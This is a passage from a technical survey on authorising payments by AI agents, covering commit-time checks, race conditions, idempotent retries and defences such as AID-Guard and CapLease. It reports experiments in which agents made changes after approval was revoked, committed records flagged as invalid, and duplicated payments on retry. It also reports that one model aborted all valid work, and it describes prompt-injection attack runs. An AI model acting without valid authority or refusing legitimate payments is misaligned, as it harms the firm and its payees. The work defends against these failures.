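$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the approval service issued it. Suppose the approval service issues the reservation at true time $t$. Its clock may be fast by $\epsilon$, so the expiry time could be as late as $t + \epsilon + \tau$. The bank's clock may be slow by $\epsilon$, so the bank may accept the reservation until the true time is $t + \tau + 2\epsilon$. With a lifetime of ten seconds and clocks accurate to half a second, the limit is 11 seconds. If the manager revokes the approval one second after the approval service issues the reservation, the payment could still go out during the next ten.

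The approval service checks for unfinished dependencies and cancelled tasks only when it issues a reservation, so neither revokes a reservation already issued. If the firm needs revocations to take effect immediately, it needs revocable reservations or a commit that both services coordinate. For ordinary invoices, which may already wait hours for approval, a delay of a few seconds before a revocation takes effect is probably acceptable.

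Tests with separate approval and ticket services compared the reservation with simpler checks. The ticket stayed the same throughout, and only the approval changed:

| Case | No check | Check of the ticket's version | Recheck of both services before the write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approval withdrawn before the check | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write | Refused | Refused |
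| Approval withdrawn after the check | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write | Refused |
| Another valid approval exists | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The 300 runs with five models are best read as a small set of deterministic tests, because the models only copied out a prepared request and every run of the same case and defence had the same outcome. In these runs, the approval always changed before the approval service had issued a reservation. A separate test on a simulated clock covered revocation during a reservation's lifetime. The reservation remained usable until it expired, as the theory predicts.

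### Latency and competing requests

Checking, issuing a reservation and using it took a median of about 47 to 48 milliseconds in total on a desktop computer. With the two services on separate cloud machines in the same zone, it took 56 to 57 milliseconds. Most of this time went to issuing and using the reservation, which any design of this kind has to do. CommitGate's checking step took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check of the same policy, averaged over repeated runs. These delays would hardly matter to the firm.

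Competing requests are a bigger problem. When 16 requests for the same record arrived together, only one succeeded. The first write changed the record's version number, which made the other 15 approvals out of date. Longer reservation lifetimes did not help.

If the firm used one version number for the entire account, each payment would invalidate every other pending approval. A separate version number for each payee's bank details would avoid this. In a related test, both protected designs completed all nine harmless cases when claims covered only the facts relevant to the effect, but none when claims used a counter for the whole service.

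### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to check proofs about a model of CommitGate in which approvals and other records can change between any two of the provider's steps. The main theorem states that every effect in the provider's log had a valid justification when it committed. It depends on complete mediation and on the provider checking and writing in one indivisible step. Further conclusions need more assumptions:

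- To conclude that the effect was actually authorised, the policy must include every condition that matters.
- To rule out pooling, services must issue claims honestly and never reuse an identifier, and nobody else may be able to forge a claim.
- To obtain the $\tau + 2\epsilon$ limit, the clocks must stay within $\epsilon$ of the true time.

Counterexamples in Lean show that the guarantees can fail without some of these assumptions.

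The proofs also compare version numbers, so they assume that a record never returns to an earlier number. If the firm restores Acme's old bank details after a suspicious change, it must save them as version 9, because reusing the number 7 would make approval 3 valid again.

CommitGate's proofs, unlike Agenra's, do not cover the code that carries out the checks, which is written in Python. The proofs also leave out crash recovery, policy changes, and whether the provider keeps its list of used reservations long enough.

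### Approvals that did not cover what ran

Agent products have already had failures of this general kind. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories in which an approval did not cover what the product then did. In 12, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval was stale because a script, configuration entry, policy or something similar had changed.

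None of the advisories concerns payments, but many have an obvious equivalent:

| What the user approved | What ran | Equivalent for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| A command on the screen | A different program | The screen shows one account and the money goes to another |
| One exact command | The same program with other arguments | Approval of €1,200 also permits €1,900 |
| A run on one machine | The run on another machine | The money leaves a different account |
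| A script | The script after somebody rewrote it | The payee's details change after the approval |
| An action in a queue | The action after the policy became stricter | A queued payment ignores a new, lower limit |

An approved command and the command that runs can differ by a single space. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes this flaw in OpenClaw, an agent that users run on their own machines. OpenClaw removed spaces from the ends of words when it showed a command to the approver, but kept them when it ran the command. An attacker could add a space to the end of a program's name and cause a different program to run from the one the approver saw. A payment system could make the same mistake if it cleaned up account numbers only for display, which would defeat the purpose of rules that bind a payer's consent to a particular amount and payee.

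OpenClaw's developers released a fix for the rewritten-script problem on 7 March 2026 that tied each approval to the script's contents. According to GitLab, a review the next day found that the fix missed scripts for two other programs, Bun and Deno. A complete fix followed on 9 March.

A last-minute recheck of the approval would not have helped with most of the 17 failures, because it cannot check a command's arguments if the approval never recorded them. The firm has to store the full details of each payment in the approval, and show them to the approver, before a check at commit can compare them.

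The collection cannot show how common these failures are. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the other four concern the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro was also the only person who classified them. A language model independently classified 12 of the advisories and agreed in 11 cases on which condition the fix addressed.

### Full marks for revoked changes

Benchmarks that score only the final result can miss unauthorised effects. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the account holder could revoke. In one condition, the account holder revoked it immediately before the agent's first change to the account. Five models attempted each task: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

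Without a check at commit, every model except Qwen made the revoked change in all three tasks. τ-bench's official scorer gave all 12 of these runs full credit, because it compares only the final database with the expected one. Qwen rarely completed a task, but it also got full credit for one revoked change.

With a check at commit, none of the revoked changes went through, but the official scorer counted each of these runs as a failure. A team choosing between the two systems by score would pick the one that makes unauthorised changes.

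The models could not have known about the revocation, so these results reflect the scorer and provide little evidence about the models' judgement. The check refuses any change after a revocation, so unauthorised changes could not occur with it in place. Every agent that received a notice of the revocation withheld the change, but Qwen never received one because it never made the query that would have triggered it.

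### What agents do when their authority changes

A larger study tested whether agents notice such changes and whether a notice helps. Each of the five models did 18 tasks that involved reading records, preparing a change and making it. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and its conditions held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or could check the status at any time with a tool.

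The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised effect, with no protection in place. Unless it states otherwise, each figure is out of 36 runs:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
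| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

A notice greatly reduced unauthorised completions for every model. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the change together with the preparation request, before any notice could arrive. To rule out other differences between runs, Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs in which the model had behaved identically until the change. Unauthorised completions fell for every model in these pairs too. They fell from 29 of 34 pairs to 0 for Sonnet and from 14 of 22 to 3 for Qwen.

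The status tool helped only when the agent used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol used it regularly. A firm that gives its agent such a tool cannot assume that the agent will check before it pays.

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not have discovered the change, so any completion after it would be unauthorised. The other 14 runs are more informative because the agent could have found the change by rereading the records. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, and Gemma completed 13. The figures for Fable cover only the runs its provider answered. Anthropic's API refused 107 of Fable's 288 requests across the whole study under its cybersecurity rules, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

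The study also ran every task with protection at commit, and no unauthorised effect occurred. This result was also guaranteed by the design, because the protection and the program that labelled the results applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 42 protected runs per model, the agent could still finish legitimately, for example by reading the new version and preparing the change again. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were refusals by its provider.

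A simpler experiment showed the models records with an explicit warning that they were no longer valid and asked them to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 such records. The other models committed few or none, but GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 valid records because it could not check them again, which would stop the firm from paying its bills.

### Approval in working agent software

The pattern was similar with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Agents fixed a software bug and then published the result, but in some runs the owner silently revoked permission to publish to the production version. Without a check of that permission, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of those runs. With the check, they never published to production. In 11 of 12 runs they published to a separately approved test version, as instructed, and in the other they stopped.

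LangChain's approval feature pauses an agent until a person approves its pending calls, but it does not check anything again when the calls run. In tests where the records or permissions changed during the pause, all 28 approved writes went through without valid authority. CommitGate refused all 28. This result is stronger evidence because the program that labelled the writes did not use CommitGate's code. After a refusal, all four larger models first read the current records. Together they then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

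An agent's own actions can also invalidate an approval. In another test, all five models put two writes to the same ticket into one message, and the user approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain carried out both, and CommitGate refused the second. The same problem would occur if a manager approved two payments based on the same balance and that balance were one of the premises.

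### Deriving the approval from the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a replacement for permissions under OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application access to an account. An OAuth permission typically allows transfers in general, whereas PAuth allows only the transfers that the user's task implies. PAuth doesn't need a separate approval for each payment.

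Suppose a user signs the task "if my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account". The signed task goes to both banks. At Chase, a language model translates it into a short program, and fixed code extracts the one transfer that Chase should expect, along with its condition. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi reports $1,200 and attaches a signature and a record of where the value came from. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and calculates that a quarter of it is $300. Chase then accepts a $300 transfer to Citi, but asks the user about a transfer of $301 or one to anybody else.

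The language model at Chase reads only the signed task and the tool descriptions, so an instruction injected into an invoice cannot reach it. The drawback is that each server receives the text of the task.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls with altered amounts, other recipients, unrelated tools or skipped conditions. PAuth stopped every adversarial call and prompted the user instead. All 100 tasks ran without a prompt when their wording specified every detail, but only 71 did with the original wording.

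Exact comparison will catch an altered amount if the expected transfer is right, so the result depends mainly on whether the model translates the tasks correctly. Two of the paper's authors checked the translations for these tasks by hand and found them correct. They argue that a mistranslation would nearly always block a legitimate call, because an attacker's values are unlikely to match a wrong rule by chance. That argument doesn't cover a translation that drops a condition. If the program left out "over $1,000", Chase would allow a payment from a balance of $800.

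The firm's instruction "pay the Acme invoice" does not specify an amount, so PAuth would ask the clerk to approve the payment. The clerk could instead sign a task that states the amount and account number. PAuth also allows the use of values that have gone out of date. If the Citi balance changes after the agent reads it, Chase will still accept the old signed balance. Sharma and colleagues leave this problem to the banks, whereas commit-time authorisation would treat the balance as a premise and check it again.

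### Authority for each field and each call

Before CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro (2026) described a system in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that focuses on where the parts of a request come from. It requires authority for each protected field, for the effect as the provider will interpret it, and for making the call at all. All three must refer to the same record of the action, so a change after the check makes the request fail. The system also uses up a single-use permission before the call runs.

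At the firm, fixed code could check an invoice number from the supplier's document and release it for that one field. The same document could not fill in the account number or mark the payment as approved. It also could not trigger a second payment, because the call itself needs authority. Without this requirement, a payment that nobody asked for could go through if all its values came from trusted records.

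In 400 test runs with coding agents, no field, effect or call got past the system without authority. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other runs, 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output, 61 lacked authority for the effect, and 35 carried out an authorised action that did not solve the task. Like CommitGate, the system relies on trusted code to decide which effects are acceptable.

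A permit can exactly match an effect that was never approved. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an approved transfer to "merchant 9", where a compromised component looks up the merchant's account and substitutes the attacker's. If the permit is issued after this step, it matches the attacker's account. The paper's system, also named CONTINUITY, requires a signed record from a trusted directory that links the merchant to the account, and it checks for revocation at commit. However, when Santos-Grueiro ran its code, the system accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8.

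Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured how much each part of a check at commit contributes. The tests changed the action, the authority or both between approval and commit, which produced 4,403 invalid requests. Checking only at approval let all of them through. Matching only the action let through 60.5%, and matching only the authority let through 39.0%. Matching both stopped every invalid request and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

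Shu's system did worse on outside tests, letting through 25% of the 2,560 attacks that Zheng and Yang had written for CONTINUITY. CONTINUITY let through none, and a reimplementation of CommitGuard, CommitGate's predecessor, let through 44.5%. The attacks include faults that CONTINUITY tracks and the other two do not, such as forged records of how a value changed on its way to the provider. The reimplementation also used a different policy and provider from CommitGate's, so the 44.5% is not an estimate of CommitGate's failure rate. These results give the firm a reason to list the ways a payment can change between approval and commit, and to confirm that the policy has a claim for each.

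## Concurrent requests, lost responses and retries

A payment can match its approval and still break one of the firm's rules, because another payment is in progress or because an earlier attempt went through without the firm knowing. Both problems existed long before AI agents, but agents probably make them more common, since several can share an account and an agent that gets no answer often tries again.

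### Two payments, one cap

Suppose Acme sends two invoices for €1,200 each, and a manager approves both. Two agents submit the payments at the same moment. The €2,000 cap leaves room for only one of them today, but the monitor handles the requests in parallel:

| Step | Payment A | Payment B | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "spent today: 0" | | €0 |
| 2 | | Reads "spent today: 0" | €0 |
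| 3 | Passes, since 1,200 ≤ 2,000 | | €0 |
| 4 | | Passes, since 1,200 ≤ 2,000 | €0 |
| 5 | Writes €1,200 and pays | | €1,200 |
| 6 | | Writes €1,200 and pays | €1,200 |

Acme receives €2,400. The counter is also wrong, because the second write replaced the first instead of adding to it. The monitor would therefore allow another €800 that day, for a total of €3,200.

A reservation prevents this. Let $s$ be the amount paid to Acme today and $r$ the amount reserved for payments still in progress. For a new payment of amount $a$, the monitor tests

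$$s + r + a \le 2000$$

and, if the test succeeds, adds $a$ to $r$ in the same indivisible step. Payment A reserves €1,200. Payment B then fails, because 0 + 1,200 + 1,200 is more than 2,000. When the bank confirms payment A, the monitor moves the €1,200 from $r$ to $s$. If the bank confirms that the payment failed, the monitor removes the amount from $r$. If the outcome is unknown, the amount stays reserved. The sum $s + r$ never exceeds €2,000, so the cap holds in whatever order the requests arrive.

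The account balance needs the same treatment. If the account holds €2,000, two payments of €1,200 to different suppliers can stay within both suppliers' caps but overdraw the account. The monitor should therefore reserve each payment's amount against the cap and the balance together.

The difficult part is making the step indivisible. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes a function that reads a balance of $100, checks that it covers a withdrawal of $99 and writes the new balance. Two simultaneous calls can each withdraw $99. Putting the three operations into a database transaction may not prevent this, because under a common setting called Read Committed, both transactions can read the old balance before either writes. The code also has to lock the record when it reads it, or the database has to run in serializable mode, which gives the same result as running the transactions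 one at a time.

### The same race in web shops

Attackers have exploited such races to steal money. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved coins out of accounts faster than the exchange updated the account balances. Flexcoin lost all the Bitcoins it stored and shut down.

Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 popular web shop applications, which ran on about two million sites, to find out how common the flaw was. They logged the database queries from ordinary use. A program then built a finite graph of every way the logged requests could repeat and overlap, and searched it for outcomes that could not occur if the requests ran one at a time. It found 22 vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed. In three of the applications, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by sending several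 checkout requests at once.

All 22 attacks worked under the default settings of popular databases. Stricter settings would have stopped only five. In the other 17, the programmers had put the check and the write into separate transactions or used no transactions at all, so the database could not treat them as a single unit. A monitor that reads the daily total through one call and updates it through another has the same flaw, whatever database it uses.

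Shops could run for years without noticing the flaw, because ordinary customers rarely check out in the same few milliseconds. Testing a payment monitor with one agent at a time would miss it for the same reason. The problem has persisted since the 2017 study. In *RACEDB*, Chen, Kwon and Lee describe request races as a significant threat to web applications and say that automated detection often falls short.

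### What the agent can do about races

Research on agents has seldom examined race conditions. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by main subject and found only two on time-of-check to time-of-use races.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether measures on the agent's side can reduce such races. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. The researchers labelled a task vulnerable if a later call relies on something an earlier call read and another process could change it in between. By this definition, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. They tried three measures with GPT-4o as the agent:

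- A model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Fused tools ran two calls back to back without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

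With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which is too small to mean much. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans. It may include only cases the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. In that case the real share would be much higher.

Such measures will probably help little. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit for rewriting to change the plan much. An instruction such as "pay the invoice if the balance covers it" requires the agent to read the balance before paying, however a model rephrases it. The monitor had only tool descriptions, but whether a pair of calls is risky depends on the task.

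Fusing the calls helps most, but a shorter gap mainly protects against accidents. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests per second, as the Flexcoin thief may have done, can still send about 70 in 0.07 seconds. Running two calls quickly does not stop anyone else from changing the record between them, although Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic. Only the service that holds the record can prevent such changes. A better model would not solve this, because another agent or a clerk using online banking can change the balance without any notice reaching the model.

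### A lost response and a second payment

The other race involves a single invoice. If the bank makes the €1,200 payment but its reply gets lost, the agent gets the same timeout as if the request had never arrived. Sending the payment again may pay Acme twice, and doing nothing may leave Acme unpaid.

An idempotency key makes a retry safe in either case, provided that the second request has the same key and the bank still has a record of it. Suppose the first payment went through:

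| Second request | What the bank does | Acme receives in total |
|---|---|---|
| Same key, same details | Returns the first result | €1,200 |
| Same key, amount changed to €1,900 | Refuses, because the details conflict | €1,200 |
| Same key, after the bank has deleted its record | Pays again | €2,400 |
| New key, same details | Pays again | €2,400 |

An agent can easily cause the last case, because many programs generate a new key for each tool call. A library that repeats the call after a timeout can reuse the key. But if the model reads the timeout message and proposes the payment again, the program treats this as a new call and generates a new key. The bank can't tell the repeated payment apart from a payment for a second invoice of the same amount.

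Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents do this. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain in one of four ways. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8%:

| Source of uncertainty | Runs with an equivalent second call |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
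| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates were similar across the three families, at 36% to 44%. Retrying is often right, since the first attempt may have failed, but the harm comes from treating the second call as if it had its own approval.

Single-use permissions do not prevent a retry from duplicating a payment. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms a $500 transfer, the system issues a single-use token, and the transfer succeeds, but the agent does not receive the acknowledgement. The agent asks again, the system issues a second token, and the user pays $1,000 in total. Each token was used only once, so a check for reused tokens does not detect the duplicate.

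### One record for each confirmation

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, ties permission to the user's confirmation instead of to a token. It creates a record for each combination of an exact action and a confirmation, with a budget $b$ for the number of times the action may happen. A second request for the same action under the same confirmation returns the existing record without increasing the budget.

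Each permitted use goes through three states. It starts as issued. Just before the call to the provider, CapLease changes it to prepared, in an indivisible step that only one of several competing requests can complete. It becomes committed once the provider returns a matching receipt. CapLease derives the idempotency key from the record, the number of the use and the tool:

$$k = H(\nu \parallel j \parallel \mathrm{tool})$$

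Here $\nu$ identifies the record, $j$ numbers the use, $\parallel$ joins the values and $H$ is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input. If the agent replans or the program restarts, CapLease therefore arrives at the same key, and the bank recognises the repeat. Xu and colleagues summarise the guarantee as

$$N_{\mathrm{effect}} \le N_{\mathrm{admit}} \le N_{\mathrm{issue}} \le b,$$

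where the three counts are the effects that occur, the uses CapLease admits and the uses it issues. The first inequality holds only if the provider honours the key. CapLease can promise to admit one payment, but it cannot stop a bank that ignores keys from making that payment twice.

If the firm owes Acme two separate payments of €1,200, it needs two confirmations or a budget of two payments. The confirmation screen must also give repeated clicks the same identifier, or a manager who clicks twice will authorise two payments.

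In tests on 282 workflows, CapLease issued no second permission and allowed no duplicate effects. SUDP, an earlier protocol that grants each exact operation a single use, blocked every reuse of the old grant but issued a new one every time the agent asked again. These results follow almost directly from the two designs. The 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted processes at 12 points were more informative. Some duplicates occurred when the provider didn't honour the key, but none occurred when it did.

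Xu and colleagues also built a simpler design, a central ledger with the same records and transitions as CapLease but without the signed document that CapLease gives the agent's executor. It had no failures either, so the firm doesn't need a special token format, only a durable record of which confirmations it has used. The added delay is small, averaging 0.92 milliseconds for the three transitions.

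CapLease depends on recognising when two calls mean the same thing, even if they format the amount differently or list the fields in a different order. A simple comparison missed 13.9% of 324 equivalent pairs, while rules written for each tool missed 0.9%. In another 324 pairs, the rules never mistook two different actions for the same one. CapLease also depends on having correct information about tools. In tests that mislabelled tools with side effects as read-only, unsafe calls got through in 97% of 9,584 cases.

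### AID-Guard's three checkpoints

CapLease handles an uncertain payment by retrying with the same key. But sometimes the firm needs to give up on a request and send another. Suppose the €1,200 payment is stuck between the firm and the bank, and after an hour the statement still doesn't show it. If the firm sends a replacement with a new key and the original then arrives, the bank pays both because the keys differ.

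*AID-Guard*, by Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, covers this case. The system of the same name keeps one reservation for an approved effect from the approval until the outcome is certain, including through a replacement. It has three checkpoints before anything reaches the provider:

1. The first (H1) ties a proposed action that has passed the policy check to one transaction in AID-Guard's records, so the same evaluation cannot start two.
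2. The second (H2) uses up the person's confirmation if the policy requires one, reserves one use from the approved quota, and issues a single-use permission. All of this happens in one indivisible step.
3. The third (H3) takes place in the component that holds the provider's credentials. It marks the permission as claimed and the reservation as in flight. If two requests present the same permission, only one can claim it.

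Each checkpoint looks up the current approval, policy and identity again, because any of them may have changed since the previous checkpoint. At commit, AID-Guard reloads the request it stored, so a compromised agent cannot substitute a different account number after the third checkpoint. If the approval depends on provider data that can change, such as the version of the supplier's bank details, the provider must also check that data as it carries out the request.

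If the response is lost, AID-Guard first queries the provider for the payment's outcome. If the payment went through, AID-Guard records the result and closes the reservation. If the outcome is still unknown, it keeps the reservation charged and sends no replacement, because a missing reply doesn't prove that the payment failed.

AID-Guard allows a replacement only after the provider has confirmed that the first payment did not happen and never will. To ensure that it never will, the provider permanently cancels the first request and rejects it if it arrives later, which AID-Guard calls a delivery fence. AID-Guard can then either release the reservation or transfer it to exactly one successor, which must request the same payment. A different amount would need a new approval.

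### At most one effect

For a reservation $r$, let $\mathcal{E}_R(r)$ be the set of effects charged to it, by the original request or its successor. Tong and colleagues claim that

$$|\mathcal{E}_R(r)| \le 1.$$

When the payment and its cancellation reach the provider together, the provider must process one of them first. If it processes the payment first, the cancellation fails, AID-Guard detects the payment, and no successor is created. If it processes the cancellation first, it rejects the payment, and only the successor can then make one. AID-Guard's database allows each reservation only one owner at a time and each request only one successor, so a second successor cannot appear alongside the first.

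For a provider outside AID-Guard's own database, the claim depends on four things that the provider must offer:

- a stable identifier for each request, tied to its details;
- a way to cancel a request that also blocks late delivery;
- a lookup that distinguishes a completed payment from a cancelled one;
- a record of the outcome that lasts as long as the firm might retry.

The claim also assumes that there is no other route to the provider and that AID-Guard's gateway, database and keys are sound. The proofs are sketches on paper. Tong and colleagues supplemented them with a program that explored a small model of payment and recovery, with 312 states and 7,192 transitions. It found no state in which a payment had gone through while AID-Guard held authority to replace it. The model covers one request with at most one successor, so the check cannot rule out errors that occur only with more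 requests at once.

### Tests against Stripe and Resend

Most tests of agent monitors use simulated providers. Tong and colleagues also tested AID-Guard in the test mode of Stripe, the payment company, where no money moves. They ran 210 trials in seven groups of 30, which included ordinary payments, exact retries, retries with changed details and attempts to bypass the credentials. Every trial had the outcome they had specified beforehand. Stripe's records contained exactly one payment whenever one was supposed to exist, and none from the attempts to bypass AID-Guard.

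In a further 30 trials, which tested replacing a payment, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one successor. In another ten trials, the program crashed after Stripe cancelled the payment but before AID-Guard recorded the cancellation. After the restart, AID-Guard blocked any successor until it had looked up the cancellation at Stripe. Ten trials with Resend, an email service, also produced one delivered message each. Resend keeps its idempotency keys for only 24 hours, so a later retry would not have the same protection.

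In the 30 trials closest to a real race, one process tried to confirm a Stripe payment while another simultaneously tried to cancel it. The cancellation won every time and no charge went through, so the trials don't show what happens when the confirmation wins. That could still happen in up to about 10% of races with the same timing (the upper 95% confidence bound). Separate trials covered payments that completed before the response was lost, but none of those included a competing cancellation.

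The results also don't show how much the fence contributes. Tong and colleagues removed parts of AID-Guard one at a time. When they removed the check of the request at commit, altered requests went through. Removing single-use permissions or the fence caused no additional effects, because the provider's own idempotency and cancellation rules prevented them. A firm whose bank has equally strong rules may get much of the benefit by using them correctly. The fence matters when the firm's replacement request has a different key, but the test did not isolate that case.

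### Attacks on AID-Guard's approvals

Tong and colleagues also tested whether AID-Guard would stop a fully compromised agent. They submitted 44 attack sequences from AgentDojo directly, without a model. All 44 caused harm without protection. AID-Guard blocked all of them and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. In another test, they told four models to issue the same sequences. The models caused 98 harmful effects in 176 runs without AID-Guard and none with it.

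In these tests, the approval listed the exact calls and arguments from the benchmark's reference solution, so an attack that needed any other consequential call would fail. The result shows that AID-Guard enforces a correct approval, but it does not show whether a firm could write approvals that precise.

Exact approvals are also expensive in lost work. On 48 ordinary runs each, the number of completed tasks changed as follows:

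| Model | Without AID-Guard | With exact approvals | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 | 20 | −43.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 42 | 25 | −35.4 |

The intervals around these losses are wide, from about 15 to 67 points across the two models, but neither includes zero. Of the 38 failures that did not also occur without protection, 33 involved a permitted tool with slightly different arguments from the reference solution. A small difference is usually harmless in the wording of an email or a calendar entry but never in an account number, so a payments team would probably lose less than these averages suggest.

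Looser approvals recovered some of the loss. In a new run, Tong and colleagues compared exact approvals with approvals that left certain fields open, such as the text of a message, and then allowed each approval to cover up to three calls:

| Model | Exact, one use | Some fields open, one use | Some fields open, three uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
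| Qwen3 Max | 17 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

None of the 864 attack runs caused harm. Exact approvals did worse here than in the first run (12 tasks against 20 for DeepSeek), which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Nearly all the improvement came from allowing each approval to be used three times. The firm could accept that for looking up an invoice, but using a €1,200 payment approval three times would permit €3,600 in payments unless the daily cap prevented it.

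### Speed and comparisons with other defences

A successful request took a median of 6.8 seconds with AID-Guard and 2.9 seconds without it. The three checkpoints accounted for about 70% of the added time, and most of the rest came from storing the request safely before sending it. Recovery took longer, averaging 10.0 seconds after a lost response and 14.5 seconds when AID-Guard had to confirm that nothing had happened. Four extra seconds hardly matter for an invoice that has waited hours for approval. Tong and colleagues describe the prototype as unoptimised. CapLease's own steps took 0.92 milliseconds, which suggests that durable records need not be slow, although that figure excludes the rest of the request.

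In one comparison, Qwen3 Max was instructed to carry out the 44 attacks. Of these, 42 caused harm without protection, 38 with CaMeL, 29 with Spotlighting (which marks untrusted text in the prompt), 14 with Progent and none with AID-Guard. These results do not establish a ranking. CaMeL has to trust the user's request, so giving the model the attack as an instruction probably corrupts the plan from the start, whereas AID-Guard had a list of the correct calls. The count of prevented attacks also includes cases where the model did not follow the instruction.

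The defences seem to rank differently against ordinary prompt injection. In the same 144 attack runs with DeepSeek, neither Spotlighting nor AID-Guard allowed any harmful effects, but Spotlighting completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks and AID-Guard completed 20. Only one attack succeeded without any defence, so this comparison is also weak evidence about security.

A fairer test combines the other defences with AID-Guard. Tong and colleagues took actions that the undefended agent, Spotlighting, CaMeL and Progent had let through, then tampered with each in five ways after admission. Without AID-Guard, the 20 attacks caused 12 harmful effects and four duplicates, and the provider rejected the other four. AID-Guard blocked all 20 and preserved all eight valid requests. The other defences are not claimed to cover tampering after admission, so the result mainly shows that a tool call still needs protection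 on its way to the provider, even after a good decision about it.

AID-Guard and CapLease both require a retry to draw on the original approval. CapLease is the simpler choice if the bank honours idempotency keys and the firm is willing to wait for an uncertain payment to resolve. AID-Guard also lets the firm safely replace an uncertain payment, but only if the bank can permanently cancel the original request.

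### When the provider offers no atomic check

Many providers will not check the firm's records as they make a payment. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that checking just before submission does not close the race with such a provider. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the last check relates to the effect. For a payment, the four possibilities that Shajari lists could look like this:

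| Relation between check and effect | Example for a payment | Race that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | The bank checks the approval and debits the account in one step | None for the records in that step |
| Fenced | The bank rejects any request with an outdated version number | Changes that have not yet reached the bank |
| Controlled intent | Trusted code stores the payment and can stop it until it is sent | Any change after sending |
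| Adjacent in time | The gateway checks and then calls the bank | Any change between the check and the debit |

Shajari's main example is a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The system authorises the order under version 41 of the agent's limits. Before a worker sends the order, new market evidence reduces the limits, and the version becomes 42. A worker that compares the order's version with the current one will reject the order. But if the limits change just after the comparison, the broker may still execute the order.

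Keeping a recent copy of the limits near the worker makes the check faster but adds another race. If the copy can be up to five seconds old, the check can still authorise payments under the old limits for up to five seconds after they change. Shajari's design refuses an action when it can't establish that the copy is fresh enough, but a copy that is fresh enough can still be out of date. His tests used one local gateway in front of a simulated broker and did not cover races with a real provider.

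How much this matters to the firm depends on the record involved. It can close some races without help from the bank:

| Race | What the firm can do alone | What would close it at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents exceed the daily cap | Make both reserve in one ledger | Nothing further needed |
| A clerk pays Acme in online banking while the agent pays too | Send the clerk's payments through the same ledger | A daily limit that the bank enforces on all payments |
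| A direct debit empties the account after the balance check | Keep a margin in the account | A check of the balance as it makes the payment |
| Somebody changes a payee stored at the bank after the check | Send the full account number with each payment | A payment conditional on the payee's version |
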